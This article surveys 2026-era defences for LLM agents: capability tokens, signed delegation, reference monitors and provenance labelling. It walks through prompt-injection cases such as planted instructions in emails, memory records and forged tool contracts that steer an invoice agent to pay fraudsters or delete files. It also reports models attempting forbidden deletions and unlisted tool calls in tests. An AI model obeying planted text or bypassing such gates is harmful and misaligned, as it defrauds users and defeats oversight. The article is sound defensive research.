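*Protecting Context and Prompts* reports that its defences detected 100% of attacks with no false positives and added 1.8% overhead. The attacks fall into six categories: injection, obfuscation, drift in meaning, poisoned context, tool chaining and replay. The main results describe one representative attack from each. An appendix lists 24 variants and explains which defence should stop each one, but gives no trial counts or per-variant results. The paper promises the full evaluation once a venue accepts it. Until then, the 100% is evidence only that the defences work on examples chosen to illustrate them. The paper also calls the six categories exhaustive without proving it.

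The category for drift in meaning has the weakest support. The attacker rephrases a forbidden request so that it no longer matches any denied name. The defence asks a language model to compare the derived instruction with the user's original request and give a score between 0 and 1. The paper labels this layer "Advisory" and says that the model isn't a security boundary, yet the headline figure includes the attacks it caught. The paper stresses that the score is deterministic, meaning that the same pair of texts always gets the same score, but that score can still be wrong. The check may also be poorly suited to invoice fraud, because an instruction to pay a fraudulent invoice seems on topic when the user has asked the agent to pay this month's invoices.

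Another example shows how much a policy's protection depends on its wording. In the tool-chaining attack, the agent searches for login details, lists a folder and then tries to read a file called "cred.txt". The policy denies names that match "\*credential\*", and the paper reports that this blocks the file. Under ordinary wildcard matching it wouldn't, because "cred.txt" doesn't contain the word "credential". The denial would still pass down the chain, as the theorem guarantees, but it wouldn't cover this file.

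In the companion paper, Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases, again without false positives. The cases repeat 11 attack patterns, with 18 explicit variants, across agent frameworks and configurations. They also recreated two published attacks, on OpenAI's Atlas browser and on a server connecting agents to GitHub, and blocked both. In the Atlas test, the policies already denied access to credential files and restricted outside network addresses. This fairly tests whether the monitor enforces a rule, but it can't show how often a company would have had the right rule in place before the attack.

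The guarantees also depend on three stated assumptions: attackers can't break the cryptography, the services that hold keys and policies are trustworthy, and applications can't bypass the enforcement points. These assumptions are reasonable for a security design.

### Passing authority between agents

In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, the agent signs each derived prompt with its own key. Two other designs from 2026 have a party with less reason to cheat do the signing. Both use signed delegation chains, which record each party that authority has passed through, such as the finance director, the invoice agent and a helper agent.

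Each entry in Tallam's chain names the party receiving authority, its permissions, the time and an expiry. The delegator signs the entry, so the invoice agent would sign the helper's. The helper's effective authority is the intersection of all the permissions in the chain that haven't expired, and no entry can outlast the one before it. If an agent tries to delegate a permission it doesn't hold, the system rejects the delegation as malformed. The policy algebra would quietly trim the same request, but rejecting it seems better for catching attacks, since a sudden request for 50,000 euros is a warning that someone should see.

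Tallam tested a small implementation on 5,000 random chains with up to six steps. Its answer matched the mathematical intersection every time, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to expand authority. Each decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The agents and surrounding systems were simulated, so the test shows that the code computes intersections correctly and quickly, but it provides little evidence of how a live agent would behave under attack.

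*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps each agent's private key in a separate program, the kernel, which signs on the agent's behalf. An attacker who takes over the agent's code therefore still can't copy the key. To start a helper, the invoice agent has to ask the kernel, which checks that the helper's permissions are a subset of the agent's, enforces a maximum depth and limits the helper's credential to the agent's remaining lifetime.

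The two designs also differ in how authority ends. Tallam's chain records what the delegator could grant at signing. If the finance director signs a delegation on Monday and loses the right to approve payments on Wednesday, the delegation stays in force until it expires. Tallam therefore bans open-ended delegations and requires long-running jobs to renew theirs periodically. In AgentKernel, revoking one agent's credential immediately cancels those of every agent below it. For payments, a company would probably want both short lifetimes and revocation.

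Both designs are vulnerable to stolen keys. In Tallam's design, a thief with the director's key can sign new delegations as the director. AgentKernel relies on a central registry to vouch for every agent, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with the registry's key could forge any identity. They also leave formal proofs to later work and report no experiments on the delegation mechanism.

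Zou and colleagues argue that signed subsets protect a company from its own mistakes, because a careless policy at one stage can't exceed the limits signed at the stage before. This protects every stage except the first, which has no earlier limits to constrain it. If the director signs a cap of 200,000 euros instead of 2,000, every later policy can comply with the wrong cap.

### Who writes the boundary?

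*Protecting Context and Prompts*, which presents the algebra, calls policy writing its biggest limitation and sums up the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". It doesn't try to prove that any policy is complete. The companion paper also provides the mechanism and leaves users to supply the policy.

In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) illustrate the danger with an invented case. A financial firm's assistant reads client records, market data and a news feed, and the only action it can take is to draft emails for a manager to review. An attacker plants text in a news item, the assistant drafts a recommendation that a client wire money, and the busy manager sends it. The assistant needed a rule that news may inform a summary but not a recommendation to act. Kumar and Jha say that software could have enforced this rule, but nobody had written it down. They blame the lack of shared methods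 for writing such rules, because security engineers, AI trainers and evaluators each have their own vocabulary and their specifications are hard to combine.

They are probably right about the neglect, but their rule is harder to enforce than they suggest. A monitor can compare a payee with a list, but to decide whether a paragraph recommends an action, it has to judge meaning, which in practice would mean using another model. A more mechanical rule could keep account numbers found in the news feed out of client emails, but the monitor would need a reliable record of where each number came from.

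Writing more rules doesn't remove every difficulty. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that some safe programs will always be missing from a list of approved ones. The setting is an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must approve each one before it runs. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The programs can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time.
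- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, such as never making a forbidden payment.
- Every approval must come with finite evidence that a machine can check.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it in every case. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it silently, then makes a forbidden payment if it stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If a rulebook could certify every safe program and no unsafe one, the gatekeeper could search for a certificate while also running the computation. Eventually, either the computation would stop or the search would find a certificate showing that it never will. That would solve the halting problem, so no such rulebook exists.

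The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until the forbidden payment happens, but a thousand steps without that payment don't prove that the next step is safe. Pérez-Acle shows that, for rules about keeping secrets or eventually answering every request, no procedure can confirm every compliant program or every violation.

A longer rulebook doesn't help either. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and makes the forbidden payment if it finds one. Such a certificate would be wrong, so the rulebook never issues one, and the program keeps searching without ever making the payment. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

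Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs. Of those that could be classified, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. An attacker who knows the length of the test can make a program wait until the test is over, so this result is reassuring mainly about programs that are unsafe by accident.

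The theorem still allows several useful approaches. A gatekeeper can approve only programs in a simple form known to be safe, as the Linux kernel does with small extension programs, though this means rejecting some harmless programs. Limiting how long the program can run also makes the question answerable, but a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program. A monitor can also let the program run and block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

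The finance director's boundary uses this last option. The monitor only has to compare each payment with a finite list and a number, not predict everything the agent might do, so it always reaches an answer. If the agent writes a script to process invoices, the monitor can apply the same test to each payment the script attempts, even when nobody could have certified the script in advance. Pérez-Acle's proof takes the rule as given, so it doesn't help decide which accounts belong on the list.

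## How is a signed boundary enforced when the agent calls a tool?

The reference monitor enforces the boundary by forwarding a tool call only if a valid permission covers it. In tests, the cryptographic part of this check has rarely failed. Attackers have more success with calls that bypass the monitor and with actions that existing permissions already allow.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the user asks the invoice agent to pay supplier B's invoice for 1,900 euros, which is within the finance director's cap. A full set of checks would run as follows.

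1. *Admission.* Before the model reads its stored notes, software drops any whose tag doesn't verify. A forged note saying that supplier B has changed banks never reaches the model.
2. *Proposal.* The model writes a call to the payment function, with an account number and an amount. No money moves yet, because the model doesn't hold the bank password.
3. *Parsing.* The monitor converts the arguments to one standard form. It strips the spaces from the account number, for instance, and rejects an amount written "1.900", which means 1,900 in Germany and less than two in Britain. It then has to send the bank this standard form, since the bank might read the original text differently.
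4. *Token and scope.* The monitor looks for a capability token, an unforgeable and limited permission for a stated action on a stated resource. It verifies the token's signature or MAC, then checks that the tool, the account and the amount all fall within the token and the director's boundary.
5. *Freshness and single use.* The monitor refuses a token that has expired or that it has already accepted. Each token carries a unique number, called a nonce, and the monitor keeps a list of those it has seen.
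6. *Execution.* The monitor, which does hold the bank password, makes the payment.
7. *Log entry.* The monitor records the call, its decision and the result. It logs refusals too, since they may be the first sign of an attack.

Step 4 has to check the arguments as well as the tool's name. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes "within-tool hijacking", in which the attacker leaves the payment tool and the amount alone and changes only the recipient. Its monitor compares the arguments with what the user authorised, and refuses a changed recipient or a repeat of an approved transfer. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success against the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero and reduced utility on tasks without attacks by 2 percentage points. But when a task needs a permission that nobody foresaw, ToolFence uses a separate language model to decide whether to add it. This makes the system more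 useful, but it also means the boundary isn't inviolable, because a model can widen it.

### Every call, outside the model

Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* treats a token in the model's prompt, with an instruction not to act without one, only as advice to the model. It adds a gate outside the model that checks tokens independently. Despite the advice, four GPT models attempted the forbidden deletion in 62% to 100% of trials when hostile text arrived in a memory record with a genuine tag. In a separate test, three GPT models attempted a deletion without a token at least 99.4% of the time. The gate refused all of these attempts, and about 98% of authorised deletions still went through.

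The gate covers only the actions on its list. Two of Leong's models requested an action that wasn't on the list, and the request reached the tool in 38% of trials with one model and in all trials with the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro also tried three times to call an unlisted code-execution tool. The sandbox had no such tool, so nothing ran, but a real one might have deleted the files directly. The invoice agent could similarly bypass the gate through its web browser, or through scripts on a machine that stores the bank password. If only the monitor holds the password, the agent can't get past the bank's login page by either route.

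Admission checks need the same coverage, for tool results as well as memory. Even complete coverage would leave some risk. Leong ran prepared conversations through 37 models and found that hostile text in the conversation produced the forbidden call 45.2% of the time on average. Replacing the unverified text with a notice that it had failed verification reduced this to 2.5%. The remaining calls came from a few OpenAI models that acted on the harmless conversation left behind, and stopping them would have required a gate on the tool.

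The gate should also refuse a call whenever it can't complete its check, such as when an argument is missing or the key server is down. If the rules are crude, this default can block legitimate requests. One of Leong's tests sorted requests by source labels the researcher had attached in advance. The strictest setting cut attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate high-risk request that came from a user or a tool.

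### From Encrypted Prompt to AgentCap

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, March 2025) describes an early version of this idea, in which the user's current permissions are attached to each prompt and a server checks every call the model makes against them. The permissions can depend on circumstances, such as whether the user has typed a password in the last five minutes. In one of Chan's examples, the agent fetches a recipe from a web page that also contains an order to email the user's password to a stranger. The permissions allow fetching the page but not sending the email, so the server blocks the email.

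The attachment contains the permissions and a public key, and the server checks that the key matches the private key it holds for those permissions. Despite its name, the scheme doesn't encrypt the prompt. The key check seems weaker than a signature over the permissions, because an attacker who had seen the public key for a higher permission level could copy that key and its permissions into a prompt. More fundamentally, the server will run any harmful call that the current permissions allow, as Chan acknowledges.

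In November 2026, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replaced standing permissions with tokens that last seconds. Their system, AgentCap, wraps the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it. The engine requires all of the following, shown here with the values from a sample banking policy:

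- The system hasn't suspended the agent.
- The policy lists the tool.
- Protected arguments, here the recipient, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy permits the declared purpose, which for a payment must be paying a bill or sending money.
- The agent's trust score is high enough, here at least 0.8.
- The agent already holds a token for each prerequisite, here reading the balance.
- The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination of permissions.

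The engine signs the token with Ed25519, a standard digital signature scheme. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and includes the ID of the decision's log record so that an auditor can trace why it was issued. The sample payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Before the tool runs, a separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, has calls left, and matches the agent, action and resource in the request.

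The declared purpose offers little protection on its own, because the model supplies it and a hijacked model can declare "pay bill". The recipient check matters more, and it depends on labels that record where each value came from.

AgentCap would also need two additions to enforce the finance director's boundary. Its "budget" counts calls, not euros, and the policy language has no field for a maximum amount. The token doesn't contain the recipient either. The engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, then relies on the trusted wrapper to send the same recipient to the gateway. One of Leong's token designs includes a hash of the call's arguments, so changing the recipient would invalidate the token.

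The trust score, which starts at 0.8, is meant to catch an agent that repeatedly triggers refusals or abnormal results. Each of these lowers the score from *t* to 0.7*t*, while each normal result raises it to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*). Three refusals in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274, and the sample policy suspends the agent below 0.3. But the same policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so with these defaults a single refusal would block payments until the agent had produced 79 normal results. An attacker who can't steal money could still delay payment of real invoices by sending one email that provokes a refused call.

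An agent can pass part of its authority to a helper in the same session. Write *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the number of calls, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for how many more times the token can be passed on. The helper's token, marked with a prime, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

Because *d* falls at every step, the chain must end. The gateway follows the chain from the helper's token back to the engine's original, checking every signature and revocation along the way. In the paper's scenarios, it rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. But the resource has to stay the same, so this rule, unlike policy intersection, can't narrow a helper's permission from all suppliers to one.

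### What AgentCap achieved on benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran all 949 attack cases in AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, once per configuration.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
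| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without attacks, utility fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Issuing a token and verifying it each took less than a tenth of a millisecond. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 74.88% of AgentDojo's user tasks under attack, compared with 59.64% for Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes the policies while the agent runs. Progent completed fewer tasks partly because its policies often refused legitimate values that the model had failed to predict.

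The two zeros are probably not due to the gateway alone. Some of the attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled untrusted. Others only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a gateway on tools can't prevent. The policies stayed the same for GPT-5.4, so the gaps were presumably still there, and the newer model resisted the attacks that could have used them.

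Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also had the descriptions of the user tasks in front of them when they wrote the policies, an advantage that a company wouldn't have. They did write the policies before the tests, without rules aimed at particular attacks. Even careful policies can contain mistakes. The paper's policy checker found that a customer-service agent could never delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another rule forbade it to hold at the same time.

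### A sandbox with real files

Leong tested the admission check and the gate together in a sandbox with real files. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran 50 trials in each of nine scenarios, for a total of 1,350. The software never showed tokens to the model, and any token it issued covered one folder of temporary files. Leong compared the file lists before and after each trial to see what the agent had deleted, without relying on the gate's messages.

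| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or untagged record | 750 | All rejected before any model call |
| Genuine tag, hostile text, no token | 150 | 123 deletion attempts, all refused |
| Genuine tag, hostile text, token; target outside the folder | 36 | 31 attempts, all refused |
| The same, with a path that climbs out of the folder | 36 | 21 attempts, all refused |
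| The same, with a link that leads out of the folder | 36 | 34 attempts, all refused |
| The same, with a target inside the folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
| Deletion that the owner approved | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 trials |

No files outside a token's scope were deleted in any trial. The gate blocked 83 deletion attempts because their targets were outside the folder, and three more because they specified no path.

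The 34 attempts through a link show why the parsing step matters. A symbolic link is an entry in one folder that leads to a location elsewhere, and this one led from the temporary folder to the project's files. A check that only compared the written path with the name of the permitted folder would have allowed all 34 attempts, since each path began with the right folder, and the agent would have deleted files outside the scope in 28 of the 36 trials. Leong used a check that follows the link first and then compares the real location. A payment monitor has the same problem if the bank accepts nicknames for saved payees, because the monitor can't safely approve a payment to "supplier B" without identifying the account the bank will look up.

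The gate was less obstructive than the figure of 120 successful deletions out of 150 suggests. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 48 of 50 trials and Gemini in 47, but Claude in only 25. The test limited each response to 500 tokens, which often cut off Claude's calls. When Leong repeated the test with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Claude succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and the three models in 144 of 150. The higher limit also helped the attacker, raising deletions caused by hostile text inside the folder from 31 to 36 of 42. A trial counted as a success if the agent deleted at least one approved file. At the higher limit, the agents finished the whole cleanup in only 78 of 150 trials.

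Leong describes the experiment as a test of correctness, not robustness. A MAC check gives the same answer every time, so checking 150 records with a wrong key is much the same as repeating one test 150 times. The 83 attempts outside the folder came from only 16 hostile texts, and no attacker studied the gate's refusals and tried again. The experiment shows that the code did what its author intended on calls written by real models, but it doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would find a case the author had missed.

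### A genuine tag on hostile text

In the 31 induced deletions, the hostile record had a valid tag because a legitimate program had tagged text that an attacker wrote, so the attacker didn't need to forge one. The invoice agent could have the same weakness if a program saves each email, including any planted instructions, to the agent's memory and tags the result.

The gate also worked as designed in those trials, since its policy allowed deletions in that folder and had no rule about who asked for them. The software had already issued a token that the attacker could use, whereas in the trials without a token, the same kind of hostile record failed in all 123 attempts. Software should therefore issue a token only when the user asks for something that needs it, and the token should expire soon afterwards. Programs that save outside text should not be able to issue tokens. These measures give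 the attacker fewer opportunities, but they don't help when the user has asked for a payment and the attacker changes a detail that the policy doesn't restrict.

### Keys, clocks and missing records

Everything so far assumes that attackers don't have the secret keys. Leong uses HMAC tags, so every program that writes or checks memory records holds a secret key and must be protected. AgentCap's gateway holds only a public key, so the main secret is the policy engine's private key. A company can keep such a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key.

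Keys also need to be replaced periodically, and cancelled immediately if stolen. Leong's prototype does neither, because it creates new keys each time the program starts. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) tested signing at a larger scale, with up to 50,000 tool requests. At that size, one key produced over 80% of the signatures, so its theft would have affected most of the system. More than 7,400 failures involved the cancellation of another key, and only about 80% of verifications succeeded at any scale. The paper attributes these failures partly to the delay between cancelling a key and every verifier learning of it. During that delay, a verifier with an old list may still accept signatures from a stolen key.

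Freshness checks depend on clocks. Leong's software accepted a record if it was at most 300 seconds old:

now − t ≤ 300,

where *t* is the time written in the record. A record dated 600 seconds in the future has an age of −600, which passes. Such a record would have stayed valid for 15 minutes instead of five. The corrected rule,

−5 ≤ now − t ≤ 300,

allows for clocks that differ by a few seconds. Only someone with access to a signing key could have exploited the flaw, but it is a useful example of a mistake that no cryptographic proof would catch. It turned up in a set of 473 attacks, of which only 33 tested the checking code. The software had recorded the other 440 as blocked without sending them to the gate.

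A five-minute limit suits messages but not long-term memory, where a supplier's details may need to last for years. The software can instead use a counter, giving each new record the next number and rejecting old records whose numbers are out of date. The system must then protect both the counter and the list of used nonces. In tests that ran in a single process, Leong's software rejected all 452 tokens that were presented a second time. A monitor that loses its list when it restarts, or two monitors that don't share one, could accept the same payment twice.

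Tags on individual records can't reveal that a record is missing. If an attacker deletes the note that the bank has frozen supplier C's account, every remaining note still passes its tag check. A hash chain with regular signed statements, like the one Tallam tested, would reveal the gap. Jamshidi and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all records, pair by pair, into a single value called the root. An auditor with a trusted copy of the root can check that one record belongs to the log without reading the rest.

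### Is it the right tool, and is its description true?

The monitor identifies a tool mostly by its description. An MCP server publishes each tool's name, plain-language description and schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. None of these verifies who runs the server. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected five models to both a legitimate server and an attacker's server, then gave them a task that only the legitimate server should have handled. Each figure below is the share of 50 trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool.

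| What the attacker's tool had | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description, compatible schema | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Different name, "officially approved" style of description, compatible schema | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

In the second row, the models had almost no basis in the listings for choosing a tool, so the 100% rates may partly reflect the order in which the client presented the tools. In the other 94% of those trials, Claude asked the user which tool to use. Asking is safer, although the user may not know either.

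*ETDI* (2025) proposes signed tool definitions, which would at least establish who published each tool. The provider signs the tool's name, description, schema, version and required permissions, and the client verifies the signature. Any change needs a new version and signature, which is meant to prevent a "rug pull", where a provider wins approval for a harmless tool and then alters it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, advises checking the signature both when the client loads a tool and when the agent calls it. An attacker can still sign a tool with their own key, so the finance director's boundary would also have to specify whose payment tool the agent may use.

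Jamshidi and colleagues sign each individual request, which they call a manifest. Software puts the request into a standard form, checks it against policy and a time limit, signs it, and verifies the signature before the tool runs. In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, this process rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of bad requests. Removing the signatures raised the share of bad requests accepted from 0.8% to 18.7%, and removing the time check cut the detection of replayed requests from 99.1% to 22.8%. These results are consistent with needing both checks, but they call for caution. A correct check should catch every expired date and every invalid signature, so even the 0.8% acceptance rate needs an explanation. The paper's settings table also has placeholders instead of the signature scheme and the number of runs.

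Signing a request doesn't guarantee that the tool behaves as described. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) studies a gate that protects the agent by hiding tools. The gate reads a contract for each tool, which states what the tool needs and produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. It then plans the lowest-cost route to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tool on that route, so even a completely hijacked model can't call a payment tool that the gate has hidden.

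The attacker therefore gives false information to the gate instead of the model. If the user wants a summary of an invoice, labelling the payment tool "low risk" wouldn't expose it, because a payment isn't a step towards a summary. But if the attacker forges a contract for the tool with no requirements and the summary as its output, the payment tool becomes the easiest route to the summary and the gate exposes it. Forging what the tool needs and produces worked against all eight high-risk tools in the study, while changing only the risk label worked against a quarter of them.

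Iyer and Suresh Babu's defence, ContractGuard, has three layers. The first accepts contracts only from trusted signers, the second compares each contract with a trusted reference copy, and the third compares what a tool returns with what its contract declares. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate as layers are added.

| Attack | No defence | Signer check | Plus reference copy | Plus check of results |
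|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a contract | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A trusted signer's contract claims too much | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The tool's results differ from an honest contract | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Iyer and Suresh Babu then searched all 256 combinations of the changes they had modelled for each tool. No combination got past all three layers, but with fewer layers, some combination worked against seven of the eight tools. The user's task legitimately allowed the eighth tool. The search had also broken an earlier version of the second layer, which failed to catch a trusted signer's contract that listed no required authorisations. Across six commercial and open models, the forged contract always worked without the defence and never with it.

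The search is complete only for a simulated registry of 100 tools and the listed changes, and all the results assume that nobody has tampered with the reference copies. Someone has to review each tool and sign an accurate contract for it, which is the same burden as writing the boundary. The third layer checks only what a tool reports. It can discard a false "payment approved" from a tool's output, but if the tool has secretly sent money, the check comes too late. A tool without the bank password can't send money, which is another reason to keep the password in the monitor.

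## How can a system record where each piece of data came from?

A system can label each piece of data with its source when it arrives, and keep the label attached whenever software copies or combines the data. This works well until a language model reads the data, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input shaped which parts of the output. Researchers have tried several workarounds since 2025, but each either blocks some legitimate work or fails to record some of the input's influence on the output.

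### Two functions that nobody can fully compute

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define what a system would need to know to decide whether an agent's action is legitimate. Two of their functions concern origins:

- ℒ(x) returns the sources of an input x, such as a tool result, a memory note or the user's request.
- I(a) returns the inputs whose instructions the agent followed when it took action a.

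If the invoice agent makes a payment because of an instruction in an email, function I returns the email (influence attribution) and function ℒ returns the email's sender (source attribution). Three other functions extract the user's goal, judge whether the agent's steps so far serve it, and judge whether the next action does.

From these functions, Siu and colleagues define four properties that a secure action must have.

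- *Task alignment:* the user's goal is permitted, and the steps so far serve it.
- *Action alignment:* the next action serves the goal too.
- *Source authorisation:* every instruction the agent followed came from an authenticated source. In symbols, ℒ(x) ⊆ Auth for every x in I(a), where Auth is the set of authenticated users and system processes.
- *Data isolation:* data goes only to destinations that its sources have permission to reach.

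Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking agent that buys the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe page includes a line telling the agent which of the user's saved payment methods to use. Buying and paying for the ingredients serve the user's goal, but source authorisation fails because a website chose the payment method. The same page may also tell the agent to bake at 350°F, an instruction the user does want it to follow. Siu and colleagues therefore add an exception that allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's goal.

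This exception cancels the rule, because the combined definition already requires every action to serve the user's goal, and any action that does so qualifies for the exception. The grocery payment passes, although the paper calls it a violation. A payment to a fraudster's account could also pass, because the user did ask the agent to pay an invoice. To treat the oven temperature and the payment method differently, a rule has to specify which details of an action each source may decide, as several of the designs below do.

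Siu and colleagues present all five functions as ideals that real systems can only approximate, but part of ℒ is ordinary bookkeeping. The harness can record which tool returned a piece of text, and the company's login system identifies who is signed in. Tracking sources becomes difficult when the model rewrites the text. Software can then fall back on listing every source the model has read, which is safe but too broad. Computing I exactly would require finding which sentences influenced the model, an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Removing a text and running the agent again gives only an estimate.

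### How labels spread

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply a method from older computer security. Every value carries a provenance label, which in the simplest version is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When software combines several values, the result takes the least trusted label among them:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U,

where ⊔ means "combined with". Nine trusted sentences and one untrusted sentence make an untrusted text. Privacy labels work in a similar way. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

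Suppose the user tells the invoice agent, "Pay supplier B 1,900 euros. The bank details are in this morning's email." The payment tool requires a trusted amount and a trusted account number but accepts any text as the payment reference.

| Argument | Where the value comes from | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The user's request | Trusted | Passes |
| Account number | The email | Untrusted | Fails |
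| Reference | The user's wording plus an invoice number from the email | Untrusted | Passes, since any label will do |

The monitor blocks the call. If the label records the source as well as the rating, an investigator can use the log to find the email that supplied the account number. If the agent instead takes the account number from the finance director's signed supplier list, the number is labeled trusted and the payment goes through. The labels don't show whether a value is correct, so an amount the user mistypes is still labeled trusted.

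The table assumes that each argument has its own label. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the email and then writes the whole call, so software can't tell which argument depends on what. The basic planner that Costa and colleagues describe therefore gives the whole conversation one label and updates it with every message:

label(history) ← label(history) ⊔ label(new message).

Once the agent reads one untrusted web page, the whole history counts as untrusted, and so does every call the model then proposes. This causes over-labelling. If the agent looks up a supplier's opening hours online and the user then asks it to pay that supplier from the company's list, the monitor refuses, even though the page had nothing to do with the payment. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could reduce over-labelling by finding the messages that affected a response and generating the response again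 from those alone. Their own design, like most others, is meant to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

### Keeping the planner away from the email

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from 2025, whose lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how CaMeL works:

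1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the results of the tools.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result in a labelled variable.
3. When the plan depends on understanding an email, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answer goes into another labelled variable.
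4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the policies.

CaMeL's designers call these labels "capabilities", but they are provenance labels and shouldn't be confused with capability tokens.

An instruction planted in an email can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the email. The instruction can still change what the quarantined model extracts. If the plan is "find the account number in the email and pay it", the email's writer can supply a fraudulent number, and only a policy on the payment tool can stop the payment.

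According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that with OpenAI's o3 model it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. It needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) later tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1 in *KAIROS*. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but CaMeL completed only 38.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. The two tests used different models, and in the later one nobody was available to approve blocked actions, which may explain much of the gap.

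Some of the lost utility comes from making the privileged model write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. Developers must therefore describe every output format in advance. Stronger models handle this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

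Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that untrusted text can become trusted when one agent passes it to another, which they call boundary laundering. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

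Their fix splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and labelled variables that it does not. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on tool output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the fix. The agents ran without any policies on data, so these figures cover only hijacked plans, and nothing in the setup would have stopped a false account number from ending up in a legitimate payment.

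### Hiding only what would spoil the label

FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its planner chooses each step based on the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the conversation's label. If the result would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the result goes straight to the planner.

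The invoice agent's planner could read the full supplier list but would get only a name for the email, such as "email_1". The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES replaces it with the email's content and label when the call runs. A policy can then require a message to have a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in its body.

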